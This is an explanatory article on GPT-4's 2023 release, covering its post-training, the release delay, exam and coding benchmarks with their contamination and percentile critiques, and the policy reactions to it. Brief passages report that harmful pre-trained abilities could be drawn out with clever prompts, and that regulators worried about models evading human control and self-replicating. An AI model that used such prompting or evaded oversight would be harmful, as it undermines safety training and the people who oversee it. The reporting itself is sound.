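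| Average on multiple-choice exam questions | GPT-4 base model: 73.7 per cent | 74.0 per cent |

The first three rows use GPT-3.5 as the baseline, so they do not measure how much GPT-4 itself changed between August and March. To show that change, OpenAI mainly offered pairs of answers from the early and launch versions, which it said it chose to illustrate particular harms.

The last row is the main reason to think that post-training changed GPT-4's behaviour more than its ability. Scores on individual exams moved by up to about 13 points, some up and some down. OpenAI also warned that the pre-trained model's abilities, including harmful ones, remained after safety training, and that users could still bring them out with cleverly written prompts. The base model's confidence in its answers had closely matched how often it was right, but post-training made the match much worse.

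Multiple-choice exams test only a narrow range of abilities, though. METR (2024) tested agents built on several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mix of moderately easy tasks that required taking actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR studied post-training over time, so this gain may include updates made after March 2023 and doesn't measure the difference between GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch. Still, the result makes it unlikely that post-training improved only the model's tone. A model that misreads an instruction halfway through a long task fails the task, however much it knows. Some of GPT-4's practical usefulness therefore probably came after August 2022.

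### The forecast about acceleration

OpenAI was also concerned about how GPT-4 would affect its competitors. It used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release would start a race in which companies lowered their safety standards, spread bad practices and developed powerful AI sooner. Before the launch, it recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changing the release's timing, its publicity or the way the model was sold would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

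The forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter publicity strategy than the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish the signs of acceleration it had asked about or the size of the predicted effects, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference six more months would have made. A separate OpenAI analysis found that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come through greater demand for rival products in other countries.

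OpenAI did not wait the further six months, until September 2023, and gave no reason. It said recent releases had shown the limits of keeping a launch quiet when a model offers new abilities that anyone can easily use. It was probably referring to ChatGPT.

### How far the delay was for safety

In the same passage, OpenAI named acceleration risk as one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Its product page also gives six months, but the version of the passage that readers quoted soon after the release had eight.

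OpenAI says it began this work in early August, a little over seven months before 14 March. Eight months would reach back to mid-July, before training had ended. The six-month text has a footnote, absent from the quoted eight-month one, explaining that some safety work began earlier, including tests on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI probably decided to count only the main period of work and moved the rest to the footnote, so the change does not mean that it did two months less safety work.

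Neither figure shows that OpenAI had a finished product and held it back for safety. One forum commenter suggested that OpenAI may have needed the time to make the base model useful, and that the safety tests ran alongside this work and added little delay. Much of the evidence fits this. RLHF made GPT-4 both safer and more helpful, and any customer benefits from fewer false statements. OpenAI's staff were also working on longer inputs, images and the systems needed to run the model for many users. After ChatGPT launched in November, OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users in training GPT-4, so some of the waiting improved the product.

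But OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 faster. That model finished training in early 2022, and OpenAI was selling two versions of it by 15 March, at most two and a half months later. The same interval after August 2022 would have put GPT-4 on sale by mid-November, before ChatGPT's release. A larger model takes longer to prepare for customers, so this comparison probably exaggerates how early OpenAI could have released GPT-4, but it suggests that OpenAI chose to wait for part of the seven months.

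Microsoft's conduct suggests the same, since it judged an early GPT-4 good enough for the public at least five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 itself. The Wall Street Journal later reported, according to Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023), that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to slow down because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Those answers were a problem of both safety and quality, and OpenAI wanted longer to work on it than Microsoft did.

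Safety work therefore probably accounts for some of the delay, perhaps a few months, but the public evidence does not allow a firmer figure. Aviv Ovadya, one of the testers, argued in Futurism's *How About a Break?* that companies had few incentives to do such testing, let alone to delay releases to make time for it. By that standard, OpenAI's testing was unusually long. However, Bing's users already had GPT-4 while OpenAI was still testing it.

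## What the exam and coding scores showed in March 2023

The main public evidence for the size of the jump was a set of test scores that OpenAI published with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The scores covered both models on 34 exams and coding tests. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 of them, equally well on seven and worse on one. GPT-4 also did better on all seven standard language-model benchmarks that OpenAI reported.

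| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213, about 10th percentile | 298, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43, 31st–33rd percentile | 87, 99th–100th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Language (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature (1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |
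| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM-8K | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| LeetCode problems solved | 20 of 166 | 55 of 166 |
| Codeforces rating | 260 | 392 |

The LSAT is an American admission test for law school, and the GRE is one for postgraduate study. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. LeetCode and Codeforces are websites that set programming problems. Codeforces also runs contests and rates its users much as chess federations rate players.

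Three of the seven ties were in AP Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology, where GPT-3.5 already had the top mark of 5. Three others were in the writing exams in the table, where GPT-4 had plenty of room to improve. AP marks are whole numbers, so a small gain may not show, but one as large as the gain in calculus would.

GPT-4's lower score on AMC 10 means little. The contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a right answer, so GPT-4 got five right and GPT-3.5 got six. Random guessing would get five right on average. On AMC 12, the version for older students, GPT-4 got ten right and GPT-3.5 got five.

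GPT-4's gain on MMLU carried over to other languages. OpenAI used a program to translate the questions into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 did in English. The 24 included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have much less text for a model to learn from.

### How OpenAI ran the tests

For most exams, OpenAI used the latest public past papers or practice papers from books it had bought. It said it had not trained GPT-4 specifically for any of the exams. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI gave the model some solved examples, and the model then wrote an explanation and chose a letter. OpenAI adjusted this procedure on one paper for each exam and then ran the model once on a second paper for the final score, though it had no spare paper for the biology olympiad. It ran the model only once on the written questions and hired graders to mark the essays.

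In the exam comparison, "GPT-3.5" means a standard version of ChatGPT, which could not see images. When a multiple-choice question had a picture, the model received only a label with a meaningless file name. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI also tested GPT-4 without images. On the mathematics part of the GRE, GPT-3.5 scored 147, GPT-4 without images 157 and GPT-4 with images 163, so more than a third of the gain came from seeing the images. On most other exams, images made little difference.

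OpenAI ran the benchmarks on the GPT-4 base model. The GSM-8K result is the hardest to interpret, because GPT-4 had trained on some of that benchmark's practice problems and some from a similar collection called MATH. OpenAI advised readers to treat the 92.0 per cent as somewhere between the score of a model new to the benchmark and that of one tuned for it. OpenAI's results table lists "chain-of-thought" prompting only for GPT-4. With this kind of prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. If GPT-3.5 had to answer without it, some of the 35-point gap came from the prompt.

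Most of the gain on exams probably came from pre-training rather than RLHF, as the base model's exam scores suggest. OpenAI said on its launch page that RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers work to prevent it. OpenAI could not test the base model fairly on essays because it follows instructions poorly.

Other researchers found a similar gap on an exam that OpenAI had not used. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* tested both models on three sittings of the written German medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5 answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 85 per cent, while students averaged 76 per cent. The pass mark was 60 per cent. GPT-3.5 passed only one sitting, and GPT-4 passed all three. OpenAI had reported scores of 53 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 75 per cent for GPT-4 on a set of American questions for doctors.

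### Questions GPT-4 had seen before

A model may do well on a test because its training data contained the questions, a problem known as contamination. To check for it, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each exam question, picked three random strings of 50 characters from it and searched the pre-training data for them. If any string appeared there, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then scored the exam again without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

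OpenAI found that none of the bar exam questions were contaminated, compared with 39 per cent in the LSAT, 92 per cent in AP English Literature and 100 per cent in GRE Writing. If GPT-4 had relied on remembered answers, its scores should have dropped once OpenAI removed these questions. On the LSAT, its score rose from 163 to 169, because it had got 64 per cent of the contaminated questions right and 84 per cent of the others. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it got 76 per cent of the contaminated questions right and 60 per cent of the others. Across all the exams, scores rose about as often as they fell, and OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect. On HumanEval, a quarter of the problems were contaminated, and leaving them out lowered the score from 67.0 to 65.6 per cent.

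The check ignores answers, so it may flag a question when the model has seen only the reading passage that goes with it. It also misses any question whose wording differs slightly from the copy in the training data. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, called the method "superficial and sloppy" in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. They pointed out that changing the names and numbers in a problem would hide it from the check.

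Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence of memorisation came from Codeforces. Horace He, a programmer, had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Most of its training data ends in that month, and easy problems are unlikely to have become much harder within a week. When they gave GPT-4 only the title of a problem, it could also supply a link to the contest the problem came from, although it had no internet access.

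This does not affect the Codeforces rating that OpenAI published, because OpenAI had used recent contests. Both models ranked below the fifth percentile of human contestants in them. The finding is more worrying for exams whose questions had been public for years, where nobody could separate old material from new as easily. As AI Snake Oil noted, outsiders could not determine whether the models had trained on those questions without access to the training data.

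Contamination matters more for comparing GPT-4 with people than for comparing it with GPT-3.5. The training data of both models ended at around the same time, so GPT-3.5 could have been trained on many of the same old questions. GPT-4 may still have memorized more of them, which would explain part of its gain on those questions.

### How 85 points became 80 percentiles

The bar exam result attracted the most attention. In most of the United States, people must pass a bar exam to practise law. Many states use the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, called OpenAI's announcement one of the most celebrated moments of the AI revolution.

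The law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito ran the test with two colleagues from Casetext, a legal AI company. A few months earlier, Katz and Bommarito had tried the multiple-choice part on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Bommarito and Katz (2022) reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that the model got 50.3 per cent of the questions right with the best prompt, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They expected a language model to pass that part in the near future. When they published the paper in December 2022, GPT-4 had already existed at OpenAI for about four months.

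*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports the following results for the whole exam. OpenAI's total for GPT-4 is one point higher.

| Part of the exam | Points available | GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 multiple-choice questions | 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Six essays | 120 | 60 | 84 |
| Two practical writing tasks | 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 213 | 297 |

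GPT-4 answered 75.7 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2 per cent for ChatGPT and 68 per cent for the average student. The essays differed mainly in legal detail. On a question about expert witnesses, ChatGPT wrote slightly more than GPT-4 but omitted one of the four conditions in the relevant rule and went on to discuss a different rule. The practical tasks were too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI lent the researchers a version that accepted longer text.

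The 85-point gain in OpenAI's figures is about a fifth of the scale, but it moved the model from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th. A percentile is the share of candidates with a lower score, so the size of a move depends on how many candidates scored in between. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) gives the percentiles for different groups of candidates.

| Score | February candidates | July candidates | First-time candidates | First-time candidates who passed |
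|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 240 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 260 | 44 | 27 | 22 | 0 |
| 280 | 73 | 48 | 41 | 15 |
| 300 | 90 | 70 | 64 | 48 |
| 320 | 98 | 90 | 82 | 74 |

About 85 per cent of February candidates score between 220 and 300. GPT-3.5 scored just below that range and GPT-4 near the top of it, so a gain of 85 points was enough to overtake almost everyone. The same gain elsewhere on the scale would have moved it past far fewer candidates. A February candidate who improves from 240 to 280 moves up 56 percentiles, while one who improves from 300 to 340 moves up only about nine.

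### Which candidates to compare GPT-4 with

OpenAI did not say where its bar exam percentiles came from, and the organisation that writes the exam does not publish any. Katz and colleagues wrote in a footnote to an early draft that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. Martínez found that this matched the February chart for Illinois, which had published percentiles for its own, similar exam until 2019.

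Many people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. Nationally, about 23 per cent of July candidates are repeating the exam too, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates.

He assumed that their scores followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Official data gave an average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice part, and because examiners scale the essays to match, he doubled this to get 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the spread from the pass mark and pass rate in New York, using the formula:

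σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the pass mark, and is calculated from the share of people who fail. Martínez's percentiles imply a σ of about 35. GPT-4's score of 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 is 2.1 standard deviations below it, at the 2nd percentile.

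To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That takes out about 31 per cent of first-time candidates. GPT-4 had beaten 62 per cent of the original group, so it beat 31 of the remaining 69, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (His abstract gives the 48th, but his tables give the 45th.)

| Comparison group | Whole exam, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
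|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 2nd to about 90th | 10th to 95th | 1st to 69th |
| July candidates | 1st to 68th | 7th to 86th | 0th to 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd to 62nd | 6th to 79th | 0th to 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 0th to 45th | 0th to 69th | 0th to 15th |

The claim of a large jump between the models is better supported than the claim about GPT-4's rank. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-4 falls well short of the top 10 per cent but is still 60 percentiles above GPT-3.5. Martínez himself called the leap impressive. OpenAI also ranked GPT-3.5 too high, at the 10th percentile, when the February chart puts it at the 2nd. If both models had been compared with February candidates, the leap would have been nearly 90 percentiles.

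Martínez then checked the scores by running the multiple-choice part 50 times, and got 75.6 per cent, almost exactly the original result. But the score depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9 per cent when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5 per cent with a carefully written prompt and several worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The gap in scores between the two prompts was about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

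He had more doubts about the essays. Official graders train for the task, follow a detailed marking guide and practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. Two of the researchers who ran the test marked GPT-4's essays together by comparing them with good answers published by state authorities. At first, they knew which answers came from the model. The large gain in bar exam essays also seems odd because GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's other writing exams. The difference may be that bar exam essays depend heavily on legal knowledge, in which GPT-4 had clearly improved.

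Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official marking. They said they had marked conservatively, and that other lawyers who saw samples gave the same marks or higher. They also noted that GPT-4's multiple-choice score left it a large margin. It had 157 points from that part, so it needed 113 of the other 200 to reach 270, and they had given it 140. GPT-4 would fail in most states only if their marks were at least 28 points too generous, so the pass is much more certain than any percentile.

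The news site VnExpress reported in *Stellar or so-so?* that Katz and Bommarito stood by their conclusions, including the 90th percentile, after Martínez's criticism became public. They also planned to correct "points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. Their percentile is correct for February candidates, but Martínez had the better case about how readers would understand it, because few people who hear that a model beat 90 per cent of candidates will think of a group in which most have already failed once.

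The bar exam was less exposed to contamination than most of the other exams. The essay questions and practical tasks came from July 2022, ten months after the cutoff for most of GPT-4's training data. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams, and OpenAI's check found none of them in the training data. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) objects that nobody outside the company can verify this.

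### What exams measure

Narayanan and Kapoor considered contamination the smaller of two problems. In AI Snake Oil they argued that even an uncontaminated exam would reveal little about how well a model could do a professional's job. Bar exams and similar tests reward subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and give little weight to practical skills that are harder to test. Models have also been trained on so many similar questions that they can often succeed with shallower reasoning than a person would need.

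A human candidate's score is informative because people who have studied law for years tend to have both knowledge and practical skill, whereas a model may have one without the other. Martínez added that candidates sit the bar exam without books, while GPT-4 was trained on so much text that it is in effect taking an open-book exam. The exam also tests general law that does not match any particular state's law.

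This is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4 was as good as a lawyer in the 90th percentile, or even the 45th. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with GPT-3.5, because both models had read huge amounts of text and were in effect taking an open-book exam. It remains uncertain how much of the gain carried over to practical work. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI tools in their jobs, which no exam could replace.

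They also gave an example of how a model's success can depend on wording. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had found that ChatGPT could get a business school exam question wrong after changes that would not have fooled a person. A reader replied that GPT-4 had answered Mitchell's version correctly every time in a brief trial. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-4's advantage did not come only from remembering more.

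### GPT-3.5 with a better coding method

On HumanEval, OpenAI reported 67.0 per cent for GPT-4 and 48.1 per cent for GPT-3.5. The same table listed 65.8 per cent for a GPT-3.5 model combined with a method called CodeT. Microsoft researchers had published that result in July 2022, a month before GPT-4 finished training.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used code-davinci-002, the base of the GPT-3.5 family. The model solved 47.0 per cent of the problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it wrote at least one correct program for 92.1 per cent of them, but a user had no easy way to tell which program was correct.

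CodeT selects a program in four steps:

1. The model writes 100 programs for the problem.
2. The same model writes a large number of tests, each with an input and the output it expects.
3. A computer runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
4. Each group's score is its number of programs multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT picks a program from the group with the highest score.

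Suppose two programs pass the same three tests and a third program passes four other tests. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the single program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks one of the pair. The method works without anyone supplying the right answers because correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways.

CodeT raised the HumanEval score by 18.8 percentage points, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised it by 18.9. The two sets of tests differed slightly, since Chen and colleagues removed the examples that normally come with each problem, but the gains are close enough to show how much the score depends on method. The best HumanEval score from any system rose by only 1.2 points when GPT-4 came out.

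That does not make the two systems equally good. CodeT wrote 100 programs per task, while GPT-4 wrote one, and CodeT works only for tasks whose answers a computer can run and compare. It also helped much less on hard problems. On contest problems, it raised code-davinci-002's score from 0.7 to only 2.1 per cent, even with 1,000 programs to choose from. GPT-4 could presumably have gained from CodeT as well.

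Testing every model with one simple method is sensible because it keeps differences in technique from affecting the comparison. But it measures each model's first try, and people may be able to get much better results from the same model. On HumanEval, the gap between GPT-3.5's first-try score and the score people could get from it was as large as the jump to GPT-4. Part of what looked like a new ability in March 2023 was therefore an existing ability that had become reliable, cheap and easy to use.

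*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) later reported different scores again for the same benchmark, with 88.4 per cent for GPT-4 and 73.2 per cent for ChatGPT. When the researchers raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 775, the scores fell to 76.2 and 63.4 per cent because some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong. GPT-4 led by 15 points with the original tests and 13 with the larger set.

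ChatGPT's 73.2 per cent is higher than the 67.0 per cent OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had tested GPT-4's base model, while these researchers tested models after post-training. If so, post-training may have mattered more for coding than for multiple-choice exams, although different prompts and later updates could also have raised the scores. In any case, comparing a HumanEval score for GPT-4 from one source with a score for GPT-3.5 from another cannot measure the jump.

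On LeetCode, GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mostly on easy and medium problems. It solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones, while GPT-3.5 solved 12, 8 and none. GPT-4 still failed two-thirds of the problems overall.

To estimate Codeforces ratings, OpenAI simulated each of ten contests 100 times, allowing each model ten attempts at every problem. In about half of these simulations the model solved nothing and received a rating of zero, which lowered the average to 260 for GPT-3.5 and 392 for GPT-4. In its best contest, GPT-3.5 reached about 1,000 and GPT-4 about 1,300. GPT-4 did better but was still far below a competent human contestant.

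### What people preferred

OpenAI also compared the models on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT or to its service for developers. Each model answered every prompt once, and human raters chose the answer they thought the user would have wanted. The raters did not know which model had written which answer, and OpenAI randomised the order of the answers.

The raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2 per cent of the prompts, which is a clear advantage. Both models handle many everyday requests well, and on those the choice comes down to style. The percentage also does not measure how much better one answer was, so a preference for slightly nicer phrasing counts as much as a preference for a correct answer over a wrong one.

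GPT-4 was also more accurate, scoring 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own questions designed to draw out false statements. On its launch page, OpenAI described this as 40 per cent higher. The two figures are consistent if GPT-3.5 scored about 48 per cent and GPT-4 about 67, which would mean that GPT-4 still got about a third of these questions wrong.

OpenAI also warned on the launch page that the difference between the models "can be subtle" in casual conversation and becomes apparent once a task is complex enough. This fits the rest of the evidence, since the largest gains came on long exams and multi-step mathematics problems, where one mistake can spoil an answer. For the preference test, OpenAI had removed greetings and other very short or common prompts, on which the models would have been hardest to tell apart. The preference for GPT-4 across all ChatGPT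 prompts was therefore probably weaker than the test's 70.2 per cent.

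## How the public and governments reacted, March to December 2023

Most people who formed a view of AI in the spring of 2023 had never knowingly used GPT-4. OpenAI offered it in ChatGPT only to subscribers paying 20 dollars a month, while the free version still ran on GPT-3.5. The public and governments were therefore reacting to two models, and only some of them said which one they meant.

In Pew Research Center polls, 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in November 2021, and 38 per cent in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch. By early August 2023, the figure had risen to 52 per cent. Between the last two polls, Bing's chatbot had strange conversations with users, OpenAI released GPT-4, and well-known researchers issued a series of warnings about AI. The polls are too far apart to show which of these mattered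 most.

Pew also surveyed Americans in the week of GPT-4's release and found that 58 per cent had heard of ChatGPT and 14 per cent had tried it. By July, 18 per cent had tried it. Paying subscribers can only have been a fraction of these users, so GPT-4 probably affected public opinion mostly through news coverage and what experts said about it.

### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the end of March and eventually more than 31,000.

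The signatories gave two main reasons. The first was that AI laboratories had spent recent months in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. The second was that current systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and they cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the *Sparks* paper by Bubeck and colleagues to support this.

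Much of the letter's urgency probably came from ChatGPT's success, although the letter does not mention ChatGPT. The race had lasted for months, so it must have begun before GPT-4's release, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* traced the rush of rival products to ChatGPT. GPT-4 provided the evidence of what AI could do and the threshold for the pause.

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators and for governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. The United States and the EU later adopted versions of this tracking, but others had proposed similar measures,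 and the letter's influence is hard to establish.

### Why others refused to sign

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Margaret Mitchell, who had led work on AI ethics at Google, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter neglected harm AI was already doing. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut argued that AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change without reaching human-level intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

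Mitchell's question about the line was hard to answer. If "more powerful" meant more training compute, outsiders could not check it, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's compute. If it meant higher test scores, the result depended on the testing method, as CodeT had shown with GPT-3.5. Developers also could not be sure of a model's abilities until they had trained it, and the letter asked them not to train models above the line.

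A second objection was that setting the limit at GPT-4 favoured OpenAI's competitors. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a critic's blog post, argued that it would mainly stop OpenAI and give other companies, including some with links to the signatories, time to catch up. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company. That answers the charge about motives, but a company with a weaker model could still have kept training until it reached GPT-4's level, while OpenAI could not have trained a successor.

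Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, refused to sign for the opposite reason. According to Business Insider, he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he argued that countries should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He expected a much more powerful system to kill everyone, and on that view a six-month pause would accomplish very little. His disagreement with the signatories had little to do with how good GPT-4 was.

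Sam Altman responded to the letter at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April. He agreed with parts of it but said it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", Business Insider reported. He pointed out that OpenAI had already spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, he also said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and that the company was not doing so and would not "for some time".

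Altman also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these raised safety issues the letter left out. This was a weakness in the proposal, because a pause on larger training runs would still have allowed testers to give GPT-4 tools and OpenAI to train it further, both of which made it more useful.

Americans were more favourable to a pause than the industry was, and no major developer announced one. When the polling firm YouGov described the letter to Americans in early April, 69 per cent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Rethink Priorities, a research group, also told people that some experts opposed the idea, and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The 51 per cent figure is probably a better guide to considered opinion.

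### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users. The timing made the order look like part of the reaction to GPT-4, but the Garante's reasons were different. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, list four:

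- OpenAI had not told people how it collected and used their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on personal data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- The service did not check users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13.

All four applied to ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 as much as on GPT-4. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority's later decision on the case, traces the inquiry to press reports of a ChatGPT bug on 20 March that had exposed some users' data. The bug was unrelated to either model's ability. Liguori and Foco also mention months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT. GPT-4's release may have added to that coverage, but the Garante would have had the same case without the release.

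In April, the Garante Privacy offered in a notice titled *ChatGPT* to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. OpenAI added information about how it used data and gave people ways to opt out, and Italians regained access on 28 April, the German broadcaster DW reported.

The legal case lasted much longer than the block. The Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros in November 2024. The alleged violations included failing to report the data breach and failing to run a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI appealed, and the court annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*.

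### From Hinton's resignation to the July commitments

On 1 May, the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google after about a decade. Hinton, who had done much of the early work on neural networks, said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected his employer. He no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

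GPT-4 was part of Geoffrey Hinton's reason for leaving Google. He told MIT Technology Review that the newest language models had changed his mind about AI, and the magazine singled out GPT-4. But he also said he had been impressed when PaLM, a Google model from 2022, could explain why a joke was funny, so GPT-4 probably strengthened a change of mind that had already begun. He was also 75 and felt too old for detailed technical work, so he might have retired at about that time anyway.

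A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 16 May. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of a speech that ChatGPT had written and software had read in an imitation of his voice. The senators' main example was ChatGPT, the product the public knew, and the imitation did not require any ability that only GPT-4 had. Several senators said that Congress had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake.

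Altman testified that a new agency should license models above some threshold. He said a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to define but would need to change as methods improved, and that he would prefer one based on what models could do. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months, which would voluntarily meet part of the pause letter's request.

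Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Altman and Hinton, neither of whom had signed the pause letter. The statement was easier to support because it did not call for anyone to stop anything. It mentions no model and gives no reasons, so GPT-4's influence on the signatories cannot be judged from the text.

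On 21 July, the White House followed with voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. Promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released. The document listed GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of released models.

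This threshold was close to the one in the pause letter, but companies could keep training models above it if they tested them before release. The commitments exempted GPT-4 and, like the letter, did not define "more powerful".

### The October order and the Bletchley summit

On 30 October, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which replaced the comparison with a number. The order required companies developing potential "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government (Federal Register, 2023). These were broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it easier to build biological weapons, finding and attacking weak points in software, or evading human control.

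Companies had to report current and planned training runs, who held the models' weights, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Until the government issued a standard for the tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software attacks, influence on real events and self-replication. The Alignment Research Center had tried to test GPT-4 for self-replication a year earlier.

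The Secretary of Commerce was to define which models the duty covered. Until then, it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order does not mention GPT-4 or explain why Biden's officials chose 10²⁶, though GPT-4 may have been their reference point. The 10²⁶ threshold was well above outside estimates of GPT-4's compute, so, much like the July commitments, it applied only to the next, larger models.

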